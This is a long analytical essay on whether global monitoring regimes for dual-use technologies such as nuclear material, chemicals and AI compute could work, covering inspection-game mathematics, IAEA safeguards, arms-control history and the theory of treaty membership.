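# Could a Global Monitoring Regime for Dangerous Dual-Use Technology Work, and What Would Keep States Committed to It?

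## What a monitoring regime is and what it must do

A monitoring regime for dual-use technology is a set of rules, institutions and practices through which states watch what others do with a technology, judge whether they are keeping an agreed rule, and respond if they are not. Dual-use technology has civilian uses as well as uses, military or otherwise, that can cause serious harm. Examples include nuclear power, chemistry, biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). States have run inspection systems for nuclear material and chemicals for decades. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and a regime for AI has so far only been proposed.

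The case for global monitoring starts from harms that cross borders. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory in one country can infect people in others. A government that gives up dangerous work therefore gains little safety if others carry on, and it may fall behind them in trade or arms. So each government has a reason to continue its own dangerous work until it can see what the others are doing. It is an open question whether any system could show governments enough of each other's work, and whether they would tolerate one that did.

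### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching case for global monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough, millions of people could have destroyed a city, and a few would have done it.

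The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals inside their borders from doing what almost everyone condemns. They also cannot reliably solve problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. And motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

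The changes needed depend on who can do the damage. If individuals can, every state needs surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack, since a single lax state would give attackers a haven. If the danger is a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, states need an authority that can bind them and inspections to check that they comply, and watching citizens does not help. Caution by one actor alone does little to prevent a first strike and, according to Bostrom, almost nothing to prevent attacks by individuals.

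Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis supports far stronger policing and global governance roughly in proportion to how probable it is. He also warns that despotic governments could use the surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government committed to a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits of these measures would outweigh their risks.

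The astronomer Ćirković adds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression may produce people who want to destroy civilisation, so expanded surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so this is only a conjecture, though one worth testing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists how to design surveillance with minimal risk of abuse as an open problem. One idea it raises is using AI systems as the monitors and wiping their memories.

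Bostrom treats the policing of individuals and cooperation between states as two separate gaps in the present world order. Existing regimes mostly monitor states and their facilities, and they work largely by deterrence. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explains that such a system need not be perfect, because a cheating state can never be certain of escaping notice. But deterrence works only on those who mind getting caught, so the experience of arms control is relevant to cooperation between states and hardly at all to stopping a lone attacker who expects to die.

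### Terms

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state or company does with a technology. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreed rule, and enforcement is whatever follows the discovery of a violation. Photographing a factory by satellite is monitoring, and it becomes part of verification only when there is a rule to compare the photograph with. EUNPDC eLearning's *Concepts related to compliance and enforcement*, part of an online course from a European Union consortium on non-proliferation, similarly describes verification as a targeted search for indicators set in advance.

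"Dual-use" is a less settled term. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasts the European Commission's definition, which covers goods with both civil and military purposes, with definitions from biology that depend on who uses a technology and why. One of the biology definitions covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse. The choice matters because a rule about military use would not cover accidents at a careless laboratory.

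### One plant, six steps

A chemical plant in a country that has joined a treaty might make an ingredient for pesticides. With some changes to its reactors, it could make the starting material for a nerve agent.

The regime needs a rule clear enough for an inspector to tell when it has been broken. UNIDIR notes that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because the presence of even one banned object is a violation. This encouraged American and Soviet negotiators in 1987 to abolish their intermediate-range missiles instead of keeping a few. With a dual-use technology, a complete ban would eliminate the pesticide as well as the weapon. Suppose the treaty instead lets the plant make up to 100 tonnes a year, for farming only. If the treaty doesn't define "for farming" precisely, the owner can build up a stockpile without breaking any rule.

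A party then makes a declaration, which is its own report of its facilities, materials or activities for others to check. The government reports the plant's location, its equipment and last year's output of 80 tonnes, and inspectors can compare this with what they find. A regime that relies only on declarations can check only what its members choose to report, so it could miss a second, undeclared plant. Other states may detect that plant with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the monitored state's help.

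Inspectors then visit on a schedule or at short notice, take samples and compare the stock with the records. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together known as safeguards. Monitoring every chemical plant in the world around the clock would be very expensive, and UNIDIR judges that declarations, data analysis and random inspections work well enough at a much lower cost. Access that proves compliance may also expose secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors and hosts can reduce this risk through "managed access", which allows the host to shroud equipment or switch off certain computers. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors X-rayed missile canisters at a resolution that showed the type of missile inside but not the details of its design. However,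 if a host shrouds too much of the plant, the inspection becomes useless.

Suppose a plant's records show 80 tonnes made but only 74 sold or in store. A faulty meter, a leak or a clerk's mistake could explain the missing six tonnes, but so could diversion to a weapons programme. Technical staff usually begin by discussing the discrepancy with each other. If the answers are unsatisfactory, another member may ask for a challenge inspection, which implies an accusation. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it. A "green light" rule requires a vote in favour, which states friendly to the host may be able to withhold while the plant's staff clean the reactors.

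Somebody must then decide whether the missing tonnes amount to a violation. Inspectors supply facts, but *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a report by government experts published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, places the ultimate responsibility for judging compliance with the member states. A United Nations working paper (2024) likewise describes verification as inherently political as well as technical. According to *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), the judgement depends on how grave the case is, who makes the allegation and how credible they are, what investigative tools the regime has, and the politics of the moment.

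A state that presents evidence of violations can lose its credibility. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade others that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and that many allies distrusted American evidence afterward. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it.

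The last step is the response to a violation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. In the 1961 article that Roberts revisits, Iklé distinguished responses that only restore the earlier military balance from those that also punish. Restoring the balance is a weak threat, because a state that risks only a return to the starting point has reason to cheat even if the chance of getting caught is 90 per cent. Roberts adds that in treaties with many members, a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with its nuclear obligations, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq.

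A failure at any one of the six steps can defeat the whole regime. If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a violation would meet a response only about 53 per cent of the time. The actual rate could be higher, because the steps can cover for each other, as when a satellite finds a plant that the declaration left out. But it could also be lower, because a government planning to cheat looks for the weakest step and exploits it.

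Delays add up as well. Suppose the owner needs nine months to turn the six tonnes into weapons. Annual inspections may not reach the plant until twelve months after the diversion, questions take two more months, and the vote and the response take another two. Even if every step goes as planned, the response comes seven months too late. With inspections every three months, it would come two months before the weapons were ready.

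### Three forms of membership

A universal treaty invites every state to join and generally applies the same rules to all. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Equal treatment makes such a treaty easier to accept but more expensive to run, since inspectors spend much of their time in countries that were never likely to cheat. UNIDIR defends the expense by arguing that verification has to be based on capabilities, because any state with dual-use technology could misuse it, whatever its present intentions. A universal treaty still does not legally bind a state that stays out.

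A supplier group is smaller and monitors exports. Its members make or sell a technology and coordinate what they will export and to whom. One example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods and whose members decide by consensus. Buyers have no vote in a supplier group, so it can act without their consent. But it works only while its members control the supply, and Robert Rosner observes in the preface to Harris's volume that high-precision tools become ordinary over time.

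The remaining form is a coalition of like-minded states, which already share an aim or a sense of threat. They coordinate without waiting for everyone, and others can join if they accept the terms. The Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction comes close to this. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs panel credits it and an American programme for securing former Soviet weapons with new transparency and reporting measures. A coalition can start quickly and ask more of its members, but the state whose conduct matters most may not join.

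A regime can combine open membership with club-like restrictions on outsiders. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, is open to all states but bars its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members.

### Three tests

Whatever its form, a regime has to pass three tests. The first is whether it can detect violations in time. UNIDIR says a regime should have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for others to act, and regards complete certainty as neither achievable nor necessary. Even this standard is hard to meet for dual-use technology. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs panel, which included experts from the United States, Russia and China, conceded that some illicit procurement and development may be impossible to detect, or to confirm as illicit.

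Another test is whether members gain by staying. No world police force will enforce the agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to keep it, given what the others will do if it leaves. Safety from a banned weapon is a weak reason to stay, because outsiders may benefit from it too, and Revill and colleagues accordingly class arms control as a global public good. Regimes therefore often add club goods, which are benefits that members share and can deny to outsiders, such as trade, technology or finance. Revill and colleagues also list reputation and domestic pressure among the reasons for complying, and they warn that the value of all these benefits changes. A new weapon or a worsening rivalry can make leaving attractive to a government that joined in good faith.

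The third test is whether the burden is acceptable to the states with the least say over the rules. Disadvantaged states have little wealth, technology or influence, so compliance or exclusion is relatively harder on them. The UN General Assembly recognised this problem in 1978, when it asked for verification methods that neither discriminate nor jeopardise economic and social development. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) raises the same complaint about AI, arguing that regulatory thresholds based on compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) shut out innovators in poorer countries.

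The tests conflict. More intrusive inspections detect more violations, but they also give a government with secrets a reason to leave the regime, and they are hardest on states with few trained officials to receive the inspectors.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory can show that a bargain would hold if its members valued the future enough and could see one another's violations. Finding out whether actual governments meet those conditions requires looking at the regimes that states have run. Rosner calls the number of major violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty very small, and EUNPDC eLearning's *Reflections and outlook* describes suspected or proven cases as rare across all the treaties it covers. These counts are minimums, because they include only the violations that somebody found. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while belonging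 to the treaty that banned them, and Wasil and colleagues note that the world learned of the programme from defectors.

Statistical studies compare many states, but states choose which treaties to join. UNIDIR points out that states planning to cheat may avoid treaties with effective verification. The members of a strict treaty would then look compliant even if the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to rules at random, but they study volunteers with small stakes instead of governments.

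Engineers can establish that a seal, sensor or chip records what it should under test conditions, but this doesn't show whether a rival government would let anyone install it. The best evidence on that is often what governments and the public have said, usually before monitoring has placed any burden on them. The burdens are easier to document. Researchers can count fees, inspection days and refused export licences, though they can only estimate what a country would have built without the restrictions.

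## Theory of detection: how much inspection is enough and what it reveals

A government considering cheating weighs what it would gain if it went unnoticed against what it would lose if it were caught. Mathematicians have studied this choice since the arms control debates of the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector verifies that another party, the inspectee, keeps to legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to find it as early as possible.

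### When inspection deters

Suppose a government gains G from cheating that inspectors miss, loses L from cheating they catch, and gets zero from complying. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is zero or less when p is at least G/(G + L).

The weaker the punishment, the higher the probability of detection needed to deter a violation. Suppose G is 10. If L is 40, a detection probability of 0.2 is enough, so inspectors could miss four violations out of five and still deter the government. If L is 2, the probability must be 0.83. If L is zero, as with the responses that Iklé criticised for merely restoring the balance, detection must be certain.

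Inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent too. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes the harm f that an honest inspectee suffers from a false alarm, which occurs with probability α. The required detection probability then rises to (G + fα)/(G + L). If f is 20 and one honest year in ten ends in a false accusation, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.2 to 0.24, because honesty has become less rewarding. Raising the alarm on weaker evidence therefore increases both the probability of detecting cheating and the detection probability required.

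In Avenhaus and Okada's game the inspector announces the test procedure in advance, as several international safeguards systems do. This doesn't weaken deterrence, since a government can only be deterred by odds it knows about. The inspection dates, however, should stay unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows how to spread a few inspections over many periods when the government can count the visits as they happen. With one inspection in twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the formula gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 13 chance of a visit and the last month a 2 in 13 chance. Under that schedule, a government does equally well by cheating at once or by waiting until after the inspection. If the inspector commits to the schedule, the government complies until the inspection has taken place, and after that nothing deters it from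 cheating. An inspectorate with a small, fixed number of visits that the government can count therefore has good reason to want a right to extra ones.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors cannot open every container in a large store, so they check some at random. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA (2022)) gives a formula for how many:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items the state has declared, d is the number it has falsified, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing every falsified item. After n checks, a fraction (N − n)/N of the items is unchecked, and the chance that all the falsified items are among them is roughly that fraction raised to the power d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

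With 300 items and a β of 0.1, finding at least one of 20 falsified items takes about 33 checks, while finding at least one of 2 takes about 205. Inspectors can calculate d by dividing the amount of material a weapon needs by the amount in each container. If a weapon needs 8 kilograms of plutonium and each container holds 0.4 kilograms, a thief has to empty 20 containers. If each holds 4 kilograms, the thief has to empty only 2.

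The sample size also depends on the punishment. In the store with small containers, the government that stands to lose 40 needs to face only 4 checks, while the one that stands to lose 2 needs to face 26.

The formula assumes that an inspector who opens a falsified container will notice. Someone diverting material may instead take a little from each of many containers, so the IAEA divides its sample among measurement methods of different precision. In plants that process material in bulk, measurement error alone can hide the loss of enough material for a weapon. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. About 1 per cent of the fuel is plutonium, or 800 kilograms, and the recorded and measured amounts at such plants typically differ by 0.5 to 1 per cent. That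 leaves 4 to 8 kilograms a year unaccounted for, even if nobody diverts any. A commercial plant can be ten times larger, and Cochran concludes that its owner could divert enough plutonium for a weapon in about a month without detection.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA calls the 8 kilograms of plutonium in these examples a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive after losses in processing. For uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched and 75 kilograms if it is low-enriched.

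Inspectors must also find violations in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes a "critical time" in the inspection game, the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. The IAEA starts from estimates of how long a state would take to turn material into the metal parts of a weapon: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their purer compounds, 1 to 3 months if they are still in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Cochran lists detection goals of one month for fresh material that could be used directly in a weapon, three months for such material in irradiated form, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The agency could allow more time in states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared material.

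Cochran considers both standards too lax. He cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a technically advanced state needs only 1 kilogram of plutonium for a one-kiloton explosion, and that even a state with little skill needs just 6 kilograms for twenty kilotons. The group proposed cutting the significant quantities for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight, which would greatly increase the inspectors' work. If each container holds 0.4 kilograms, a thief has to empty 20 containers to get 8 kilograms but only 3 to get 1 kilogram, so inspectors would have to sample 161 containers instead of 33.

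He also objects that the one-month goal is too long, since the IAEA itself allows only 7 to 10 days for working metal into components. He considers that estimate realistic because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Meeting the goal would not leave time for diplomacy, or even for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to send it to the UN Security Council. He adds that actual inspections were less frequent than the goals required.

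In the IAEA's defence, the advisers who proposed the figures in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. A single one-kiloton device is also far from an arsenal, and the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else the weapon needs. The agency has since moved to plans tailored to each state. But these points defend the quantity figures better than the conversion times. If a state is ten days from finished components, even daily inspections give other governments at most ten days to respond. An effective safeguard would have to ban states from holding the metal, or at least from holding much of it.

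### What a sample leaves out

No sample of the N declared items, however large, can include a secret plant. The IAEA treats the search for undeclared material and activities as a separate objective. It put much more effort into that search in the 1990s, after discoveries of undeclared material in states that had accepted inspections of all their nuclear material.

Such plants can be small. Marvin Miller, whose analysis Cochran quotes, describes a centrifuge plant that could make 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. It would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court.

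A state that cheats will use whichever route is less closely watched. Suppose inspectors would catch diversion from a declared store 90 per cent of the time, but a secret plant has only a 10 per cent chance of being found. The state would choose the secret plant, and if it would gain 10 by going undetected, deterring it would require a loss of 90 if it were caught. More checks at the declared store would not make the secret plant less attractive. Raising the chance of finding the plant requires better intelligence or access to sites where the state says it has nothing to declare, some of which are military bases.

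### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments don't simply grant that access because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which a state that lets a rival look may also show it how to win a war. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation for the shortage of agreements, because arming is expensive for both sides and a state can prove that it is not arming by letting the other side look.

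In their model, state A monitors and state B may arm. In every period the two divide disputed goods worth 1. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, with δ less than 1, so the goods are worth 1/(1 − δ) over all periods. B can admit inspectors or stay closed, which leaves A with its own spies and satellites. Either way, B can then invest in arms at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and everyone learns of a success at once. If it fails, B has to invest again for another chance.

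A can offer B generous terms in exchange for not arming. If B stays closed, Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. In simplified notation, one is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(w − b)

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B spends k now and has probability λ of being newly armed in the next period. A conflict would then be worth w to B, compared with the b it would get if A caught and punished it. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. S, the surplus that the deal creates, is the total of 1/(1 − δ) minus what A and B would get if the deal collapsed (a and b). B loses its reward if the arming succeeds or if A detects a failed attempt. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ.

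Suppose, as an invented example, that δ is 0.9, so there is 10 to divide. Without a deal the two sides fight, and A expects 6 and B expects 3, leaving a surplus of 1. Arming reduces B's payoff by 0.2 and succeeds one time in ten, after which a conflict would be worth 8 to B. The temptation to arm is then 0.25, and the deal holds if τ is at least 0.2. A closed deal is impossible if A's satellites would notice only one attempt in ten.

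B could then admit inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call an open deal. The same inequality applies with a higher τ, and with a and b adjusted for a war in which A is better informed. But a second condition comes in as well. Let a′ be what A could expect from attacking while B is open. Then

1 + δa′ − k + δ[λw + (1 − λ)b] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left-hand side adds what A could get by using the inspectors' knowledge in an attack to what B could get by throwing the inspectors out and arming. The 1 is the value of the current period, which they have already divided. If this sum exceeds everything there is to share, no offer can keep both of them in the agreement.

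With the same numbers, the second condition holds as long as a′ is no more than about 6.7. If inspections would raise τ to 0.5, improve A's prospects in a war from 6 to 6.5 and cut B's from 3 to 2.6, an open deal is possible. If the same inspections would instead improve A's prospects to 7, A would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and B, knowing this, would keep the inspectors out. B could offer less access, but that might not reassure A. If the least access that would reassure A is more than the most B can safely give, no open deal is possible.

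In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting the weapon and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, cheating would leave both sides where they would have been without a deal, so A risks nothing by trying one, and both save the cost of arming if neither cheats. Because both gain from the deal, the monitoring never has to be perfect.

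The trade-off should be worse for dual-use technology, since inspectors have to look harder to tell a weapons programme from a civilian one. It should also be worse where the technology is close to other secrets, and in closed societies, where more is still secret. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is small-scale and quick, resembles tests of ordinary explosives, and could happen at many military bases.

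They also argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much more when the other side has none. This seems to conflict with UNIDIR's rule that a total ban is easier to verify. Both can be right, because under a ban any warhead inspectors find is proof of cheating, but they can safely miss far fewer.

The model makes three important simplifications. It assumes that A never detects arming that isn't happening, although Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much. It also assumes that inspections cost nothing to run and that enough access always makes detection certain. The last assumption is more plausible for missiles than for work that a few people can do in a small laboratory.

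### Evidence from the interwar years and the Cold War

Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection was unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription could enlarge an army quickly.

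Inspections could have dealt with this. The Allies had carried out intrusive inspections in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that they worked. But Britain would not accept them at home because it wanted to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material had run. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans worried about what Japan might learn about their defences in the Philippines.

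The American worry fits the model well, but the British one fits less neatly because much of it was about France, an ally that might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. States can have good reason to keep secrets from allies too, which suggests that the trade-off is broader than the two-state model allows.

In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman consider whether governments were really trying to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. They find little evidence that they were, either in the conference records or in internal British and American discussions. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

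American officials were aware of the trade-off early in the Cold War. The CIA observed in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. A secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency judged that Soviet leaders mainly feared inspectors would find targets for a first strike. Moscow did accept inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where they did not threaten its other military secrets, so it did not object to inspection as such.

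Coe and Vaynman then compare similar negotiations that ended differently. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. The later SALT I agreement was much like the freeze, but by then satellites could count launchers, so neither side had to let inspectors in. The negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting the silos and submarines that launched them, because satellites could see those.

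Satellites were no help in monitoring the mobile missiles that the 1987 treaty abolished. Washington first demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time, but dropped the demand when officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. A scanner at the gate of a Soviet missile plant made a deal possible. The plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages, and the scanner measured only enough of the second stage to tell them apart. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

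These cases show that negotiators considered the trade-off, but they are weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. By 1987 both the technology and the Soviet leadership had changed, and the country's political leaders had concluded that the generals were mostly hiding disorganisation. Official positions are also unreliable evidence, since Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman have a good reply, which is that if inspections revealed nothing sensitive, both governments could have agreed to whatever their most suspicious hawks demanded.

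They note that the arms races they study, including the one with Iraq, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure covers all spending in the races where the trade-off came up, and nobody knows how much of it states would have saved without the trade-off.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

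The inspection game shows why science could not settle how many inspections are enough. Suppose that 20 tremors a year look suspicious, that one of them is a test, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would find the test with a probability of 0.15, and seven with a probability of 0.35. If the test is worth 10 to the cheat, three visits deter it only if the cheat would lose at least 57 when caught, and seven only if it would lose at least 19. Now suppose that the cheat learns nothing from a single test and needs three to gain the same 10. The chance of catching at least one rises to about 0.40 with three visits and 0.75 with seven, and the losses needed for deterrence fall to about 15 and 3.

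Three inspections could therefore be enough, and even seven could be too few. A seismologist can estimate the number of suspicious tremors, but not how much a secret test would be worth to Moscow or how Washington would respond to it.

Opponents of the ban also drew on technical doubts. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how much this would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and on what other traces the work would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. The two governments disagreed about more than the number of inspections, and the talks might have failed anyway. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

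### Does better analysis give more away?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same argument over AI. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Laboratories and data-centre operators would keep records of how their chips were used. A joint US-Chinese technical body would receive narrowly specified reports of that use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring.

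Better analysis of those records would make an undeclared run easier to find, but Daley claims it would also reveal more about everything else. Routine reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of failure might show how reliable a country's chips are. Combined with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements, they might show how fast a country could mobilise its computing for war. The monitored state would also have to worry about what its rival's future AI systems could extract from stored data. It would then hand over less, and its rival would be less sure of its compliance and ask for more. The range of agreements both states would accept could therefore shrink even as the technology improved.

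In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both τ and a′. The result depends on which rises faster and on where the data come from. A rival will study satellite pictures of a data centre with or without a treaty, so what it learns from them is not a drawback of signing one. Better analysis of such pictures should make closed deals easier, as satellites did for SALT I. Daley's worry applies to data that a state hands over because of the agreement. Even there, better analysis might let the monitor manage with less data, and new technology has rescued a treaty before, as the scanner did in 1987.

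Still, that scanner was used to settle one narrow question about an object whose dimensions both sides knew. Records of chip use contain much more information, and the point about stored data has no good parallel in 1987. Daley offers no measurements of how much such records would leak, so for now his feedback loop is only a plausible risk.

One reply is managed access, such as shrouding equipment. This lowers a′, but it usually lowers τ too. Daley would also require what he calls filterability, which means the host could check for itself what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this could be made to work against a determined state.

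A neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state was complying. But Coe and Vaynman note that A has to trust the inspectors to report what they find, and B has to trust that A has no spies among them. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq.

The most ambitious way to protect secrets during inspection is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre might use one to prove that a training run stayed under the limit without disclosing its code or data. Daley reports that recent work has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, though not across a whole regime involving a hostile state. Like a sample, such a proof covers only the chips that a state has declared. *Mechanisms to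 Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems might one day review sensitive information in a similar way, but expects a regime needed soon to rely on low-tech methods.

It also recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. Inspectors would then see fewer secrets, which would make access less risky for the host state without any new cryptography. But governments would have to choose the sites early, quite possibly before they knew whether there would be a treaty.

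## Theory of commitment: why members would stay

Inspections can deter a government from cheating while it stays in a regime, but they cannot deter it from leaving openly. The economist Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that a state which gives proper notice of withdrawal no longer has to comply with a treaty, so penalties for cheating have little effect if states can leave without penalty. He regards leaving as the more basic problem. A state that cheats would normally do nothing worse than it would have done outside the treaty, so a penalty large enough to stop states from leaving should also stop them from cheating, provided that inspectors catch cheating often enough.

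### Shared aims and private costs

Suppose ten states face a common danger and agree completely about how serious it is. When a state restrains itself, it loses 5 units and every state, including itself, gains 1. If all ten comply, each gains 10 and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. If one state leaves while the others comply, it gains 9 and loses nothing, so it is 4 better off than if it had stayed. The advantage of leaving is the same however many others comply, because a state's own restraint always loses it 5 and gains it 1. If every government reasons this way, nobody complies and all ten get zero.

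The governments in this example have nothing to disagree about, yet each is tempted to leave because nine-tenths of the benefit of its restraint goes to other states. Shared values would remove the temptation only if each government valued a gain to any of the other nine at at least 44 per cent of the same gain at home. Like-minded states usually share only a fear or a rival, which is a much weaker tie than that degree of concern for one another.

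Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, observes that security interests never stay perfectly aligned, and that allies can also be competitors or later become enemies. She argues that states which trust each other's intentions can often coordinate informally, without monitoring, but start to want written rules and information exchanges when political upheaval in one of them makes its future policy hard to predict.

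### Why deep treaties attract few members

The ten governments could threaten to drop their own restraint if anyone leaves. Game theorists have proved, in results called folk theorems, that such threats can sustain full cooperation among patient players who expect to keep meeting. Barrett objects that these proofs rule out renegotiation, which treaty members do all the time. Once one of the ten has left, the other nine gain 4 each by keeping up their restraint and nothing by dropping it. The state thinking of leaving knows that they would probably keep it up.

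*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled treaties without an outside enforcer and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. The example of the ten states shows roughly why. Suppose that when a member leaves, the others carry on only if they are better off than with no regime. Six to nine members would carry on, but five would each receive 5 and give up 5, so they would stop. Six is therefore the only stable size, because a member of any larger group can leave without ending the regime, while each of the six knows that its departure would end it. Each of the six gains 1, while the four outsiders each gain 6 without contributing.

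If each state's restraint gave every state 2.5 instead of 1, full cooperation would be worth 20 to each state, four times as much as before. But three members would now be enough to make continued restraint worthwhile, so the stable group would shrink from six to three and achieve 30 per cent of the possible gains instead of 60 per cent. Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often harder to achieve when there is more to gain from it.

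Negotiators can attract more members by asking for less. Barrett thinks a "broad but shallow" treaty can be better than a "narrow but deep" one where the total cost falls as more countries take part, as with climate change. With a dangerous technology, either kind of treaty could leave some states free to build the weapon. If ten states are able to build it, a deep treaty that only six join doesn't restrain the other four, and a shallow treaty that all ten join may still allow every member to build it.

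### Making it costly to stay out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models a simplified world of identical countries and finds that stable groups have only two or three members, however many countries there are. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox". His remedy is a club, a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something that benefits them all. A club succeeds if every member gains more than it pays in dues, no member wants to leave, and members can exclude or penalise outsiders without losing much themselves.

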